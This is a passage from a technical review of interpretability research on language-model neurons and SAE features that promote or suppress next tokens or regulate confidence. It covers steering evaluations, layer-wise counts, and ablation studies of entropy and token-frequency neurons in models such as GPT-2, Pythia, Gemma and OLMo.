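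Most features scored high on at most one of the two measures. Some scored high on both, and steering with them often produced a word that tends to follow the top token. For example, one such feature in layer 18 had "contact" as its top token, and steering with it produced "lenses", which was much further down its list of tokens. Steering with another, whose top tokens were forms of "mission", produced "statement". These features seem to respond to a word and promote its usual continuation. Arad and colleagues checked this with a measure of how often two tokens occur together. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce tokens that commonly occur with their top token, whatever their output score.

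### Choosing features for steering

If the output score measures a real effect, features with high scores should be better for steering. Arad and colleagues had the model write up to 20 tokens after each of 50 prompts and counted how many tokens from L appeared per text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering, and between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size gave no improvement.

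The filter also raised the average when Arad and colleagues considered only features from the later layers, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so it did more than select late layers. However, this test counts tokens from the same list that defines the output score. It therefore shows that the effect on one neutral prompt carries over to other prompts and longer text, but not that the feature represents the concept a researcher has in mind.

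AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It pairs concepts with SAE features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A language model rates the steered text on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text with one low rating gets a low score.

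| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

ReFT-r1 is a weakly supervised steering method from AxBench, and LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning a model. Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved the score two- to threefold over the one AxBench had published. Their own run without the filter also scored higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Compared with that run, filtering improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

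They also report that SAE features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance in layer 20. This figure matches a comparison with LoRA, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, and SAE features reach 87% of its score. Simply prompting the model to mention the concept scored about twice as high as either LoRA or ReFT-r1. Filtering also removes some features and their concepts, while the other methods' scores cover the full set. Part of the gain could therefore come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer towards.

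The improvement over the unfiltered run is still good evidence that researchers should check a feature's effect before using it for steering. The evidence comes from SAE features in the residual stream of one family of models. Arad and colleagues did not test MLP neurons, which the Llama results suggest are harder to steer.

### Descriptions with two sides

Researchers now often consider a feature's effect on the output when they choose or combine descriptions. Shafran and colleagues, for example, describe their early-layer features by the inputs that activate them, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that output-based descriptions work better only in upper layers. Other methods describe both the inputs that activate each feature and its effect on the output.

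Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, trace which earlier tokens contributed to a transcoder feature's activation through the attention heads. To study the feature's effect on the output, they have the model write 15 more tokens after the feature's strongest activation, and they estimate how much the feature contributed to each. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "on" and certain verbs, so a description based only on where it fires would be vague. Its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". After "shall be conducted on", for instance, the model continues with "the basis of", but a list of single next tokens would have shown only "the".

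Descriptions that include the output still need testing by intervention. Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured how strongly each feature moved the output in the direction its description implied. Scores were low for all methods in almost all layers, but rose in the later ones. They think the scores were low because the model is redundant, so steering one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect. They suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

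Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They argue that activating examples and the logit lens both have a "locality bias", because both methods rely on a neuron's role being visible at the token where it fires. They found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also affected predictions further ahead. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a next-token logit was at an earlier position than the prediction.

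Arora and colleagues therefore measure a neuron's contribution to a later logit as

contribution = activation × gradient of the logit with respect to the activation

The gradient approximates how much the logit would change if the activation changed slightly, including effects that pass through later layers and positions. To compute it, Arora and colleagues treat the model's nonlinearities as fixed multipliers, which lets them trace thousands of neurons at once. However, the result leaves out any later neuron that would switch on or off in response to a larger change, so the method can miss compensation that an ablation would reveal.

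They then cluster neurons with similar inputs and outputs and have a language model describe the inputs and outputs separately. To score an output description, a second language model uses it to predict how the cluster affects each candidate token. On eight clusters that researchers had put together by hand, predictions from the automatic output descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured contributions, compared with 0.65 for predictions from a human expert's descriptions. For input descriptions, both scored about 0.78.

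Arora and colleagues tested the clusters by zero ablation on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing a cluster labelled as inhibiting southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. All three changes matched the labels. Ablating most of the other clusters had little effect on the top answers.

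Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method on transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They give the describing model five texts that activate the feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. The model gives output features "say" labels, as in Lin's method. A language model then groups features with related descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, suppressing the group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activations made the answer more likely. This shows that the groups affect the answer, but it doesn't test the individual "say" labels.

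Another approach is to intervene while writing the description. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives a language model tools for looking up the tokens a feature promotes, steering with the feature and scoring a draft description. The model can revise its draft and try again if the steered text doesn't fit.

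## How common are these neurons, and in which layers?

Neurons that directly promote or suppress particular next tokens are rare in the first half of a language model and much more common in the second. Several measures show this pattern in models from GPT-2 to OLMo, but estimates of how common these neurons are overall vary widely. They make up 0.5% of all neurons in one model, while suppression neurons alone make up about a quarter of the neurons in some layers of another. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted and where it set its threshold.

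### Does the promoted token follow the strongest trigger?

An early count by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, combined activations with output weights. Their model learned from Wikipedia text and had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons. They did the following for every neuron:

1. Multiply the output weights by the unembedding matrix and note the highest-scoring token.
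2. Search the training text for the neuron's strongest trigger, the point in a sentence where it fires most strongly.
3. Check whether the next token in that sentence is the token from step 1.

In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. The match rate rose quickly from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, or about 143 neurons in a layer. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

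That baseline is too low, because some tokens are much more common than others. If "the" is the top token for 5% of a layer's neurons and also follows 5% of the strongest triggers, pairing neurons and triggers at random would produce a match on "the" 0.25% of the time, about 600 times the baseline. A fairer baseline would come from shuffling the pairs within each layer. The 3.5% would probably still be well above it, but by a much smaller factor.

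In other ways the test is strict. It uses a single trigger, and a neuron that promotes "Monday" first and "Tuesday" second fails if the next token is "Tuesday". Suppression neurons nearly always fail, because the tokens they act on are at the bottom of the list. Geva and colleagues therefore also checked the next token's rank in each neuron's list and found that it tended to be higher in later layers, so the trend isn't limited to exact matches.

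They then picked the 100 neurons whose output weights, after a softmax, gave the highest probability to a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the neuron's top token followed at least one of its 50 strongest triggers. This is a low bar, as some of their examples show:

| Layer | Neuron's top token | Share of its 50 strongest triggers that the token follows |
|---|---|---|
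| 15 | part | 92% |
| 16 | line | 84% |
| 15 | each | 68% |
| 16 | played | 16% |
| 12 | jail | 4% |

The "part" neuron is a next-token neuron by any standard, but the "jail" neuron's token followed only two of its 50 triggers. The other 54 neurons had no match, although their output weights strongly favoured one token. A count based on weights alone would probably include many of them.

### Prediction neurons rise, then suppression neurons take over

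Gurnee and colleagues used only the weights of five GPT-2 medium models, which differed only in their random starting weights. They plotted the kurtosis and skew of the neurons' effects on the vocabulary, layer by layer. Prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the halfway point, then at the very end the pattern shifted suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. This was very consistent across the five models, and the Pythia models gave largely the same result.

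Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models: four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia, and three models from Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons again appeared around the midpoint. Their number peaked at about 85% of the model's depth and fell in the last few layers. The peak was around layer 20 of 24 in GPT-2 medium and layer 41 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons.

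Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's intermediate prediction after each layer. This prediction moved little towards the final one in the first half of the model, then began to approach it much faster at about the depth where prediction neurons appeared.

For each token in GPT-2 Large's vocabulary, Neo and colleagues found the neuron with the highest congruence and recorded its layer. If these best matches were spread evenly, each of the 36 layers would have about 1,400. Most were in later layers, which is one reason they studied neurons from the last five.

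This result is good evidence of which layers these neurons are in, but not of how common they are. Every token has a best match, however poor, and one neuron can be the best match for many tokens. Because congruence depends on the length of a neuron's output weights, a layer whose neurons have long output weights will also contain the best match for more tokens, even if those neurons are no more specific than neurons elsewhere.

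### Features in Gemma 2

Arad and colleagues scored SAE features across the layers of Gemma 2, partly by intervening on them. They sampled 100 features from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores, meaning that they promote the tokens they fire on. Their output scores were near zero, so boosting them did not make those tokens more likely. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores were high. Between these regions, both scores were low.

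Arad and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers may have intermediate roles. Alternatively, the logit lens, which both scores depend on, may describe these features badly.

The curves also show medians and the range that contains the middle half of the features. "Near zero" therefore describes a typical early-layer feature, and up to a quarter of the features in an early layer could have output scores above that range.

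A feature's layer also means something different from a neuron's layer. These SAEs describe the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a feature found at layer 20 may be a direction that neurons in layer 15 wrote. The curve shows where the stream contains directions that affect the output, but not which layers put them there.

### Why there is no single percentage

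The published shares differ by almost a factor of 100:

| Source | What was counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Neurons whose top token follows their strongest trigger | 16-layer Wikipedia model | Up to 3.5% of a layer |
| Lad and colleagues | Prediction neurons | Phi | Nearly 15% of a layer |
| Lad and colleagues | Suppression neurons | Phi | 25% of a layer |
| Gerstner and Schütze | Prediction and suppression neurons | OLMo-7B | 0.5% of all neurons |
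| Arad and colleagues | SAE features with an output score of at least 0.01 | Gemma 2 | About 40% of features |

The OLMo figure depends heavily on the threshold. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) first classed 1,000 neurons with high-variance logit effects as partition neurons. They then set the kurtosis cut-off for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that no partition neuron met it, at about 234 (231 after subtracting the normal distribution's 3). Out of 352,256 neurons, 1,319 counted as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons, mostly in the final layers.

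If Gerstner and Schütze had allowed 2,000 partition neurons, the cut-off would have been the same or higher, and the count the same or lower. Gurnee and colleagues used a far lower cut-off, a kurtosis of 10, for the last four layers of GPT-2 medium. A neuron with a kurtosis of 16 would pass it but fall far short of the OLMo cut-off.

The count of each type is less certain than the total. A gated neuron can promote its tokens on one input and suppress them on another, so Gerstner and Schütze estimated each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its gate and input weights. They say this estimate is not very trustworthy, so the counts of 1,319 and 410 are weak evidence that prediction neurons outnumber suppression neurons in OLMo.

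The percentage also depends on which layers are counted. If all 1,729 neurons were in the last four of OLMo's 32 layers, they would make up about 4% of the neurons in those layers, eight times their share of the whole model. The Phi figures must also be for layers where these neurons are common, because the first half of the model has hardly any.

Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between models. Lad and colleagues applied one procedure to all their models and found that Phi had five to eight times the density of these neurons in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. These ratios imply that prediction neurons make up roughly 2% to 3% of GPT-2's densest layers, and suppression neurons 3% to 5%. Lad and colleagues found Phi's high density surprising and noted that Phi models outperform others of similar size. But three models from one company are too few to show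 that density is connected to performance, and Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than the other two.

Gurnee and colleagues report that 1% to 5% of neurons are "universal", which means that a neuron in a separately trained model fires on much the same text. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold, though they say there is no principled value for it. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But the total is not a count of next-token neurons, because it also includes many early neurons that detect the current token and leaves out any prediction neuron without a close match in the other models.

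The 40% for Gemma 2 is not comparable with the neuron counts, because it is a share of SAE features and depends partly on how many features researchers choose for the SAE. The threshold score of 0.01 is also low, because it means a very large boost raises the probability of one listed token by about one percentage point.

The counts would be easier to compare if they used the same cut-off for every model and gave results for each layer. It would also help to measure random vectors against each model's own unembedding matrix as a baseline, since a few tokens with unusually long vectors can raise the kurtosis of any neuron. This would still count neurons by their output weights, and none of the counts above compares every neuron's activations with the next token across a large sample of ordinary text.

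### Training or position?

A neuron in the last layer has no later layer to act through, so it can only affect the prediction at its own position. This would be true even in an untrained model. In that sense every last-layer neuron is an output neuron, and we learn little from finding output neurons there.

However, being in a late layer doesn't make a neuron act on a small, coherent set of tokens. A last-layer neuron with random output weights would slightly raise or lower the logits of tens of thousands of unrelated tokens. In the OLMo 2 model that Avrahamy and colleagues followed through training, high kurtosis developed mostly in the middle and final layers. The order of the layers didn't change, so training must have produced the high values.

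A neuron's layer can still affect how likely training is to make it track the next token. Training adjusts a last-layer neuron's output weights only according to their direct effect on the prediction. An early neuron can also reduce the model's errors by supplying information to later layers, so training pushes its output weights less strongly toward the directions of particular tokens.

The lack of later layers cannot explain the whole curve. In GPT-2 XL, prediction neurons peak about 85% of the way through the model, with about seven layers remaining. They then become less common in the last few layers, where neurons have the least opportunity to act through other components. Prediction and suppression neurons both affect the output directly, so a neuron's position doesn't explain why one type replaces the other.

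Agreement between separately trained models doesn't settle the question either. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons in one GPT-2 medium model tended to have their closest matches at a similar depth in other GPT-2 medium models. This shows that training reliably puts the same kinds of neurons at similar depths. But the models all have the same architecture, so any effect of position would be the same in each.

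#### The problem with measuring early layers

The logit effect is also a better guide to late neurons than to early ones. Geva and colleagues point out that lower layers may represent tokens differently, so their test could miss neurons there that help predict the next token. The low counts in early layers are therefore best read as minimums.

Gerstner and Schütze compared layers without using the unembedding matrix, so their result doesn't depend on how well the logit lens works. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The median was positive in the early and middle layers, where neurons tend to add more of what they detect, and negative near the end, where they tend to remove it.

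This measure doesn't show which tokens a neuron affects, and its pattern across layers is less general. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights fire very often and are mostly in the first quarter of the model. Prediction and suppression neurons, by contrast, are concentrated in the late layers of both GPT-2 and the gated OLMo-7B.

#### Models that repeat their layers

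Looped models help separate a layer's position in the stack from its distance to the output. They run the same block of layers several times for each prediction, often with a few layers before and after the block that run only once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured the fraction of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of several such models. In most of them, these neurons tended to be in the layers after the repeated block.

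One of the models studied is a version of Llama 3.2 1B with four opening layers, a block of six layers that repeats, and four closing layers. When the block runs 32 times, each prediction takes 200 layer steps, and the closing layers are the last four. The block's last layer is the tenth of the model's 14, but on the first loop 190 steps still follow it. A neuron in that layer that promoted "an" would do so on every loop in which it fired, including early loops long before the model outputs its prediction. But this model started out as an ordinary Llama, so some of its neurons may simply be in the same layers as they were in the original.

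Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance with 1.4 billion parameters, is the exception. It has no closing layers and runs its whole stack of 24 layers four times. Its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block, so the first layers of each new loop have to turn token predictions back into a form the model can work with. Training adds up the prediction errors from all the loops, which rewards a usable prediction at the end of each one. Prediction neurons can therefore develop in layers with many steps still to come, provided the same layers also have to produce the output.

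## Why do some late neurons fire before a token and push against it?

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that fire far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970", even though their output weights lower the logits of years. Someone who looked only at the activations could mistake them for neurons that promote years.

The two results are compatible because the neuron can only respond to text that makes a year plausible, and years often follow such text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these suppression neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, which led them to hypothesize that the neurons work as an ensemble. In this hypothesis, each neuron is a somewhat inaccurate signal of whether a year comes next, but the neurons' errors are partly independent,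 so together they give a more robust and better calibrated estimate. If the estimate is well calibrated, a year follows about 60% of the time when the model gives years a probability of 60%.

### A calculation with years

Suppose the text makes a year plausible at 100 of 1,000 positions, and a year follows at 60 of them. At the other 900 positions, a year follows 9 times. A suppression neuron that fires at exactly the 100 plausible positions will fire before 60 of the 69 years (87%) but before only 40 of the 931 other tokens (4%), so its activations make it look like a good year predictor.

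Now suppose that prediction neurons have already raised the probability of a year to 88% at the plausible positions. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), this is 2. The right value is 60%, or about 0.4, so a suppression neuron that subtracts 1.6 corrects the estimate. During training, the model's loss at each position is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually came next:

| | Loss where a year follows (60 positions) | Loss where none follows (40 positions) | Average loss |
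|---|---|---|---|
| Without the suppression neuron (88%) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.93 |
| With the suppression neuron (60%) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The neuron makes the prediction worse at 60 of the 100 positions where it fires. Training would still favour it, because confident mistakes increase the loss so much.

Weaker prediction neurons would also fix these 100 positions, but the model would then give years too low a probability where a year is almost certain. A GPT-2 neuron can push strongly in only one direction, so lowering the probability of years in some contexts but not others takes a separate neuron with opposite output weights.

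The ensemble hypothesis also relies on averaging. Suppose the right probability is 60% and one neuron's estimate is typically off by 1 in log-odds. The estimate would usually fall between 35% and 80%. Averaging nine such estimates with independent errors would narrow the range to between 52% and 68%. If all nine made the same error, averaging would not reduce it.

### Evidence for the ensemble hypothesis

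Gurnee and colleagues based the hypothesis on activations and output weights. They also found that many neurons in GPT-2 fire on the same things, but very few have nearly identical weights. This fits a group of neurons that estimate the same thing with different errors. As they point out, it also fits neurons that share one common trigger but differ in their rarer triggers.

Lad and colleagues took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear probes on their activations to tell whether the next token in a passage was "ing". A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations. Every probe that used several neurons beat the probes that used one. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself.

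This shows that a suppression neuron's activation can be very informative about the next token. It is weaker evidence that the neurons work as an ensemble, because the probe's weights are fitted separately from the model. A neuron's firing can raise the probe's prediction of "ing" even when the same firing makes the model less likely to output "ing". A probe with more inputs also has an advantage whether or not the model combines them.

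Lad and colleagues also looked at how certain the logit lens's prediction was after each layer. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the final layers, where suppression neurons are densest, as we would expect if these neurons correct overconfidence. But suppression neurons can also make a prediction more certain, by lowering the probabilities of tokens other than the top one.

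Alternatively, suppression neurons may respond to the prediction neurons instead of making their own estimates. Late neurons in gated models tend to write against the direction they detect, so a suppression neuron could fire when the residual stream already pointed towards years and then reduce that signal. This could still improve calibration, but the suppression neuron's errors would depend on those of the prediction neurons. Gerstner and Schütze consider the role of these neurons an open question that needs ablation experiments.

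A good test of the ensemble hypothesis would remove all the suppression neurons for year tokens and compare the model's probabilities for years with how often a year comes next. If the hypothesis is right, those probabilities should become too high. Removing the prediction neurons instead should make them too low, and removing any one neuron should have little effect. If the suppression neurons fired much less without the prediction neurons, that would suggest that the suppression neurons respond to the prediction neurons.

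### How entropy neurons work

Some neurons reduce the model's confidence without acting on any particular set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output probabilities, which rises as more tokens share the probability. They work as follows:

1. The neuron has large output weights that are almost orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. When it fires, it adds a long vector to the residual stream but has almost no direct effect on the logits.
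2. The longer residual stream has a larger standard deviation, and the final layer normalisation divides by this number.
3. Everything else in the stream shrinks, so the differences between the logits shrink too.
4. Softmax turns the smaller differences into flatter probabilities, with the tokens in nearly the same order.

For example, suppose only three tokens are possible, and their scores before the division are 12, 8 and 4. If the standard deviation is 2, the logits are 6, 4 and 2, and the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation to 4, the logits become 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. To double the length of the stream, the neuron has to add an orthogonal vector about 1.7 times as long as the stream itself, so it needs large output weights or a very high activation.

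Gurnee and colleagues tested neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium by fixing its activation at increasingly high values. The divisor rose sharply, the entropy rose, and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer with output weights that point almost the opposite way (cosine similarity −0.886). Activating it lowered the entropy, presumably by cancelling part of what the stream already contained in that direction. In some cases, though, raising neuron 945's activation also lowered the entropy, and the researchers cautioned that the true mechanism may be more complicated.

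### Testing the mechanism by ablation

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what these neurons do at their natural activations. They first looked for directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to almost no change in any logit. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and about a dozen such directions. Six entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into these directions.

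To measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on normalisation, they did the following:

1. Mean-ablate the neuron and record how much the loss changes at each position, ignoring the sign. The mean is the total effect.
2. Repeat this with the divisor in the final normalisation frozen at its original value. The mean is now the direct effect.
3. Compute 1 − direct effect / total effect, which is the share that depends on the divisor.

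If a neuron had a total effect of 0.010 and a direct effect of 0.002, the divisor would account for 80% of its effect. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 random neurons but very different for the six entropy neurons. The divisor accounted for around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect comes from something else.

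Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small shows how this can help. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and compared the loss on individual tokens. The loss was slightly higher with the neuron working normally than with it capped where the model was right, but much lower where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake. This is the same trade-off as in the year example, applied to the whole vocabulary.

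#### Repeated text

The effect is clearest when a text repeats itself. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it, which makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first pass. The entropy on the second pass fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated sequences of six tokens, it fell by up to 20%.

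They then disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the strongest one cut neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced this head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, regardless of which token is about to be copied.

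### Token-frequency neurons

When the context gives a model little information about the next token, a sensible guess is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M is closer to these frequencies when the model is less certain. They also found neurons, which they called token-frequency neurons, that directly change how close the output is to these frequencies by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

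Neurons that act through the frequency direction can be identified by removing each neuron in the last layer twice, once with the logits free to move along that direction and once with that movement blocked, and comparing the effects. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of some neurons' effect came from that direction.

One of these neurons is number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. When it fires, the model's predictions move closer to the token frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This is possible because the model tends to overpredict common tokens. If a token makes up 5% of the text and the model gives it a probability of 8%, lowering that probability brings it closer to the token's frequency.

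Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction encodes token frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They write the probability of a token w as

p(w) ∝ frequency(w)^λ × L(w)

Here L(w) is what the context contributes, and λ measures how far the model's final vector points along the frequency direction. If one token is 100 times as common as another, the frequency term favours it by a factor of 100 when λ is 1, by 10 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0. On Wikipedia articles, λ fell as the context grew and jumped back up when the text switched to another article. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ became negative, so the model penalised common tokens. Reducing λ improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and increasing it worsened them.

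Liu and colleagues argue that a neuron changes the model's reliance on token frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along this direction. This claim is too strong because they measure λ after the final normalisation, so an entropy neuron can reduce λ by increasing the normalisation's divisor without writing along the frequency direction.

### Entropy neurons in other models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons keep a model from copying false statements. They used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activations.

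Such switches were rare. Phi-1.5 switched to copying on 0.4% of the prompts it had answered from its own knowledge, compared with 0.2% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead. On prompts where its answer had matched neither source, it switched to copying 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% with random neurons. The total number of changed answers was in the top 1% of 100 random trials for Phi-1.5, but the results were less clear for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

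Dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token ranks highest, so the switched answers must come from the neurons' remaining direct effects or from constants that some models add after the division. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these neurons affect copying than that they do so by lowering confidence.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have relatively small output weights, so a search that requires large weights could miss them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used such a search and found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence. But the comparison used only weights, so the same neurons could still fire more or less often after post-training.

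### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small as a switch. Seven "consensus" neurons fire on most tokens, and an "exception" neuron, number 2123, fires mainly when they do not. In 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the exception neuron fired on 0.5% of the tokens where all seven consensus neurons were active and on 94.7% of those where none were. An untrained copy of the model did not show this pattern.

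Balogh then removed the output of the whole layer. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by 43.3% where no consensus neuron was active and by 10.1% where all seven were. Removing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates the layer's state but doesn't control it.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, sorts neuron 2123 and 19 others into three groups and removes each group in turn:

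| Group | Neurons | Share of output size when 2123 fires strongly | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

According to Balogh, the core neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", and the differentiators suppress wrong candidates. But four of the 20 neurons (2123 and 2910 in the core, 584 and 2378 among the differentiators) have the same numbers as entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues had already identified in GPT-2 Small, an overlap Balogh does not discuss.

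The overlap suggests that the core group may be entropy neurons. Its neurons have a large output but little effect on perplexity, as we would expect from such neurons, and the common words at the top of their logit effects may matter very little. Perplexity is a poor test for entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of them from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Neuron 2123 could therefore affect the model's confidence even though removing it hardly changes perplexity.

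Balogh calls neurons 584 and 2378 a suppression pair because they usually fire on the same tokens, but they can evidently have opposite effects. In Stolfo and colleagues' experiments with repeated passages, capping neuron 584 slightly raised the entropy, while capping neuron 2378 lowered it a lot.

*Darkness Visible* also argues that the layer does harm when all seven consensus neurons are active, because it lowers the correct token's probability by 2 percentage points on average. Balogh suggests skipping the layer at these positions. But in the earlier paper, removing the layer at those positions raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true if the layer reduces confidence. For example, if it changes the correct token's probability from 90% to 80% at one position and from 1% to 5% at another, the average probability falls from 45.5% to 42.5%, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 5.

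These findings all come from one small model and one kind of text. Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but that result is almost uninformative because the search used the same neuron numbers, which belong to unrelated neurons in those models. Balogh predicts a similar structure in the last layer of deeper models, but this has not been tested. The two papers also give different figures for how often neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1 (6.2% and 11.3% of tokens).

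### Scoring a late neuron

The activation test and the weight test can each give the wrong label for a late neuron, and even the two together can leave its role unclear:

| Neuron | When it fires | Logit effect | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year prediction neuron | Often before years | Raises years | Years should become less likely |
| Year suppression neuron | Often before years | Lowers years | Years should become more likely |
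| Entropy neuron 2378, GPT-2 Small | Strongly in repeated text | Almost none | Predictions become more confident |
| Token-frequency neuron 417, Pythia 410M | More in repeated text | Lowers common tokens, raises rare ones | Output moves away from token frequencies |

A next-token score should therefore come with the sign of the neuron's effect on the same tokens. For example, "fires before years and makes them less likely" is a better label than "year neuron" for a neuron that does this.

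An ablation can then show what the neuron contributes, if the researcher measures more than the top prediction and the average loss. Entropy neurons rarely change the top prediction, and they raise the loss at some positions and lower it at others, which partly cancels in the average. Recording the entropy and loss at each position helps, as does repeating the ablation with the final normalisation frozen. For a suppression neuron, the most useful measurement is how often the tokens it suppresses actually come next at each level of predicted probability, with and without the neuron.

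## What makes a next-token neuron fire?

In GPT-2, a next-token neuron fires when the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream is high enough. Because the stream is a sum, so is the dot product. Ignoring normalisation,

w_in · x = w_in · embedding + Σ (w_in · attention head output) + Σ (w_in · earlier MLP output)

Each term measures how much one component pushed the neuron towards firing. Only attention can bring information from earlier words to the neuron's position, so it makes sense to examine the attention heads first.

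### From the neuron back to the attention heads

Neo and colleagues used the attention terms to study 200 next-token neurons in GPT-2 Large, the 40 with the highest congruence in each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Run 10,000 prompts from the Pile and keep the 20 on which the neuron's peak activation is highest.
2. Cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation. Discard prompts that are still longer than 100 tokens.
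3. Compute a head attribution score for every head on every prompt. The score is the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. A head counts as active if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Keep the heads that are active on 25% to 75% of the prompts. Show GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts for each head, and ask for an explanation of the difference.
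5. Give GPT-4 only this explanation and ask whether the head is active on each of ten new prompts.

In one case, trimming reduced a full news article to "while baseball stadiums can come and", which was enough to fire the " go" neuron. Trimming makes the prompts easy to read but favours short phrases over distant context. Step 4 leaves out any head that is active on nearly every prompt, although such a head could be the main cause of the neuron's firing.

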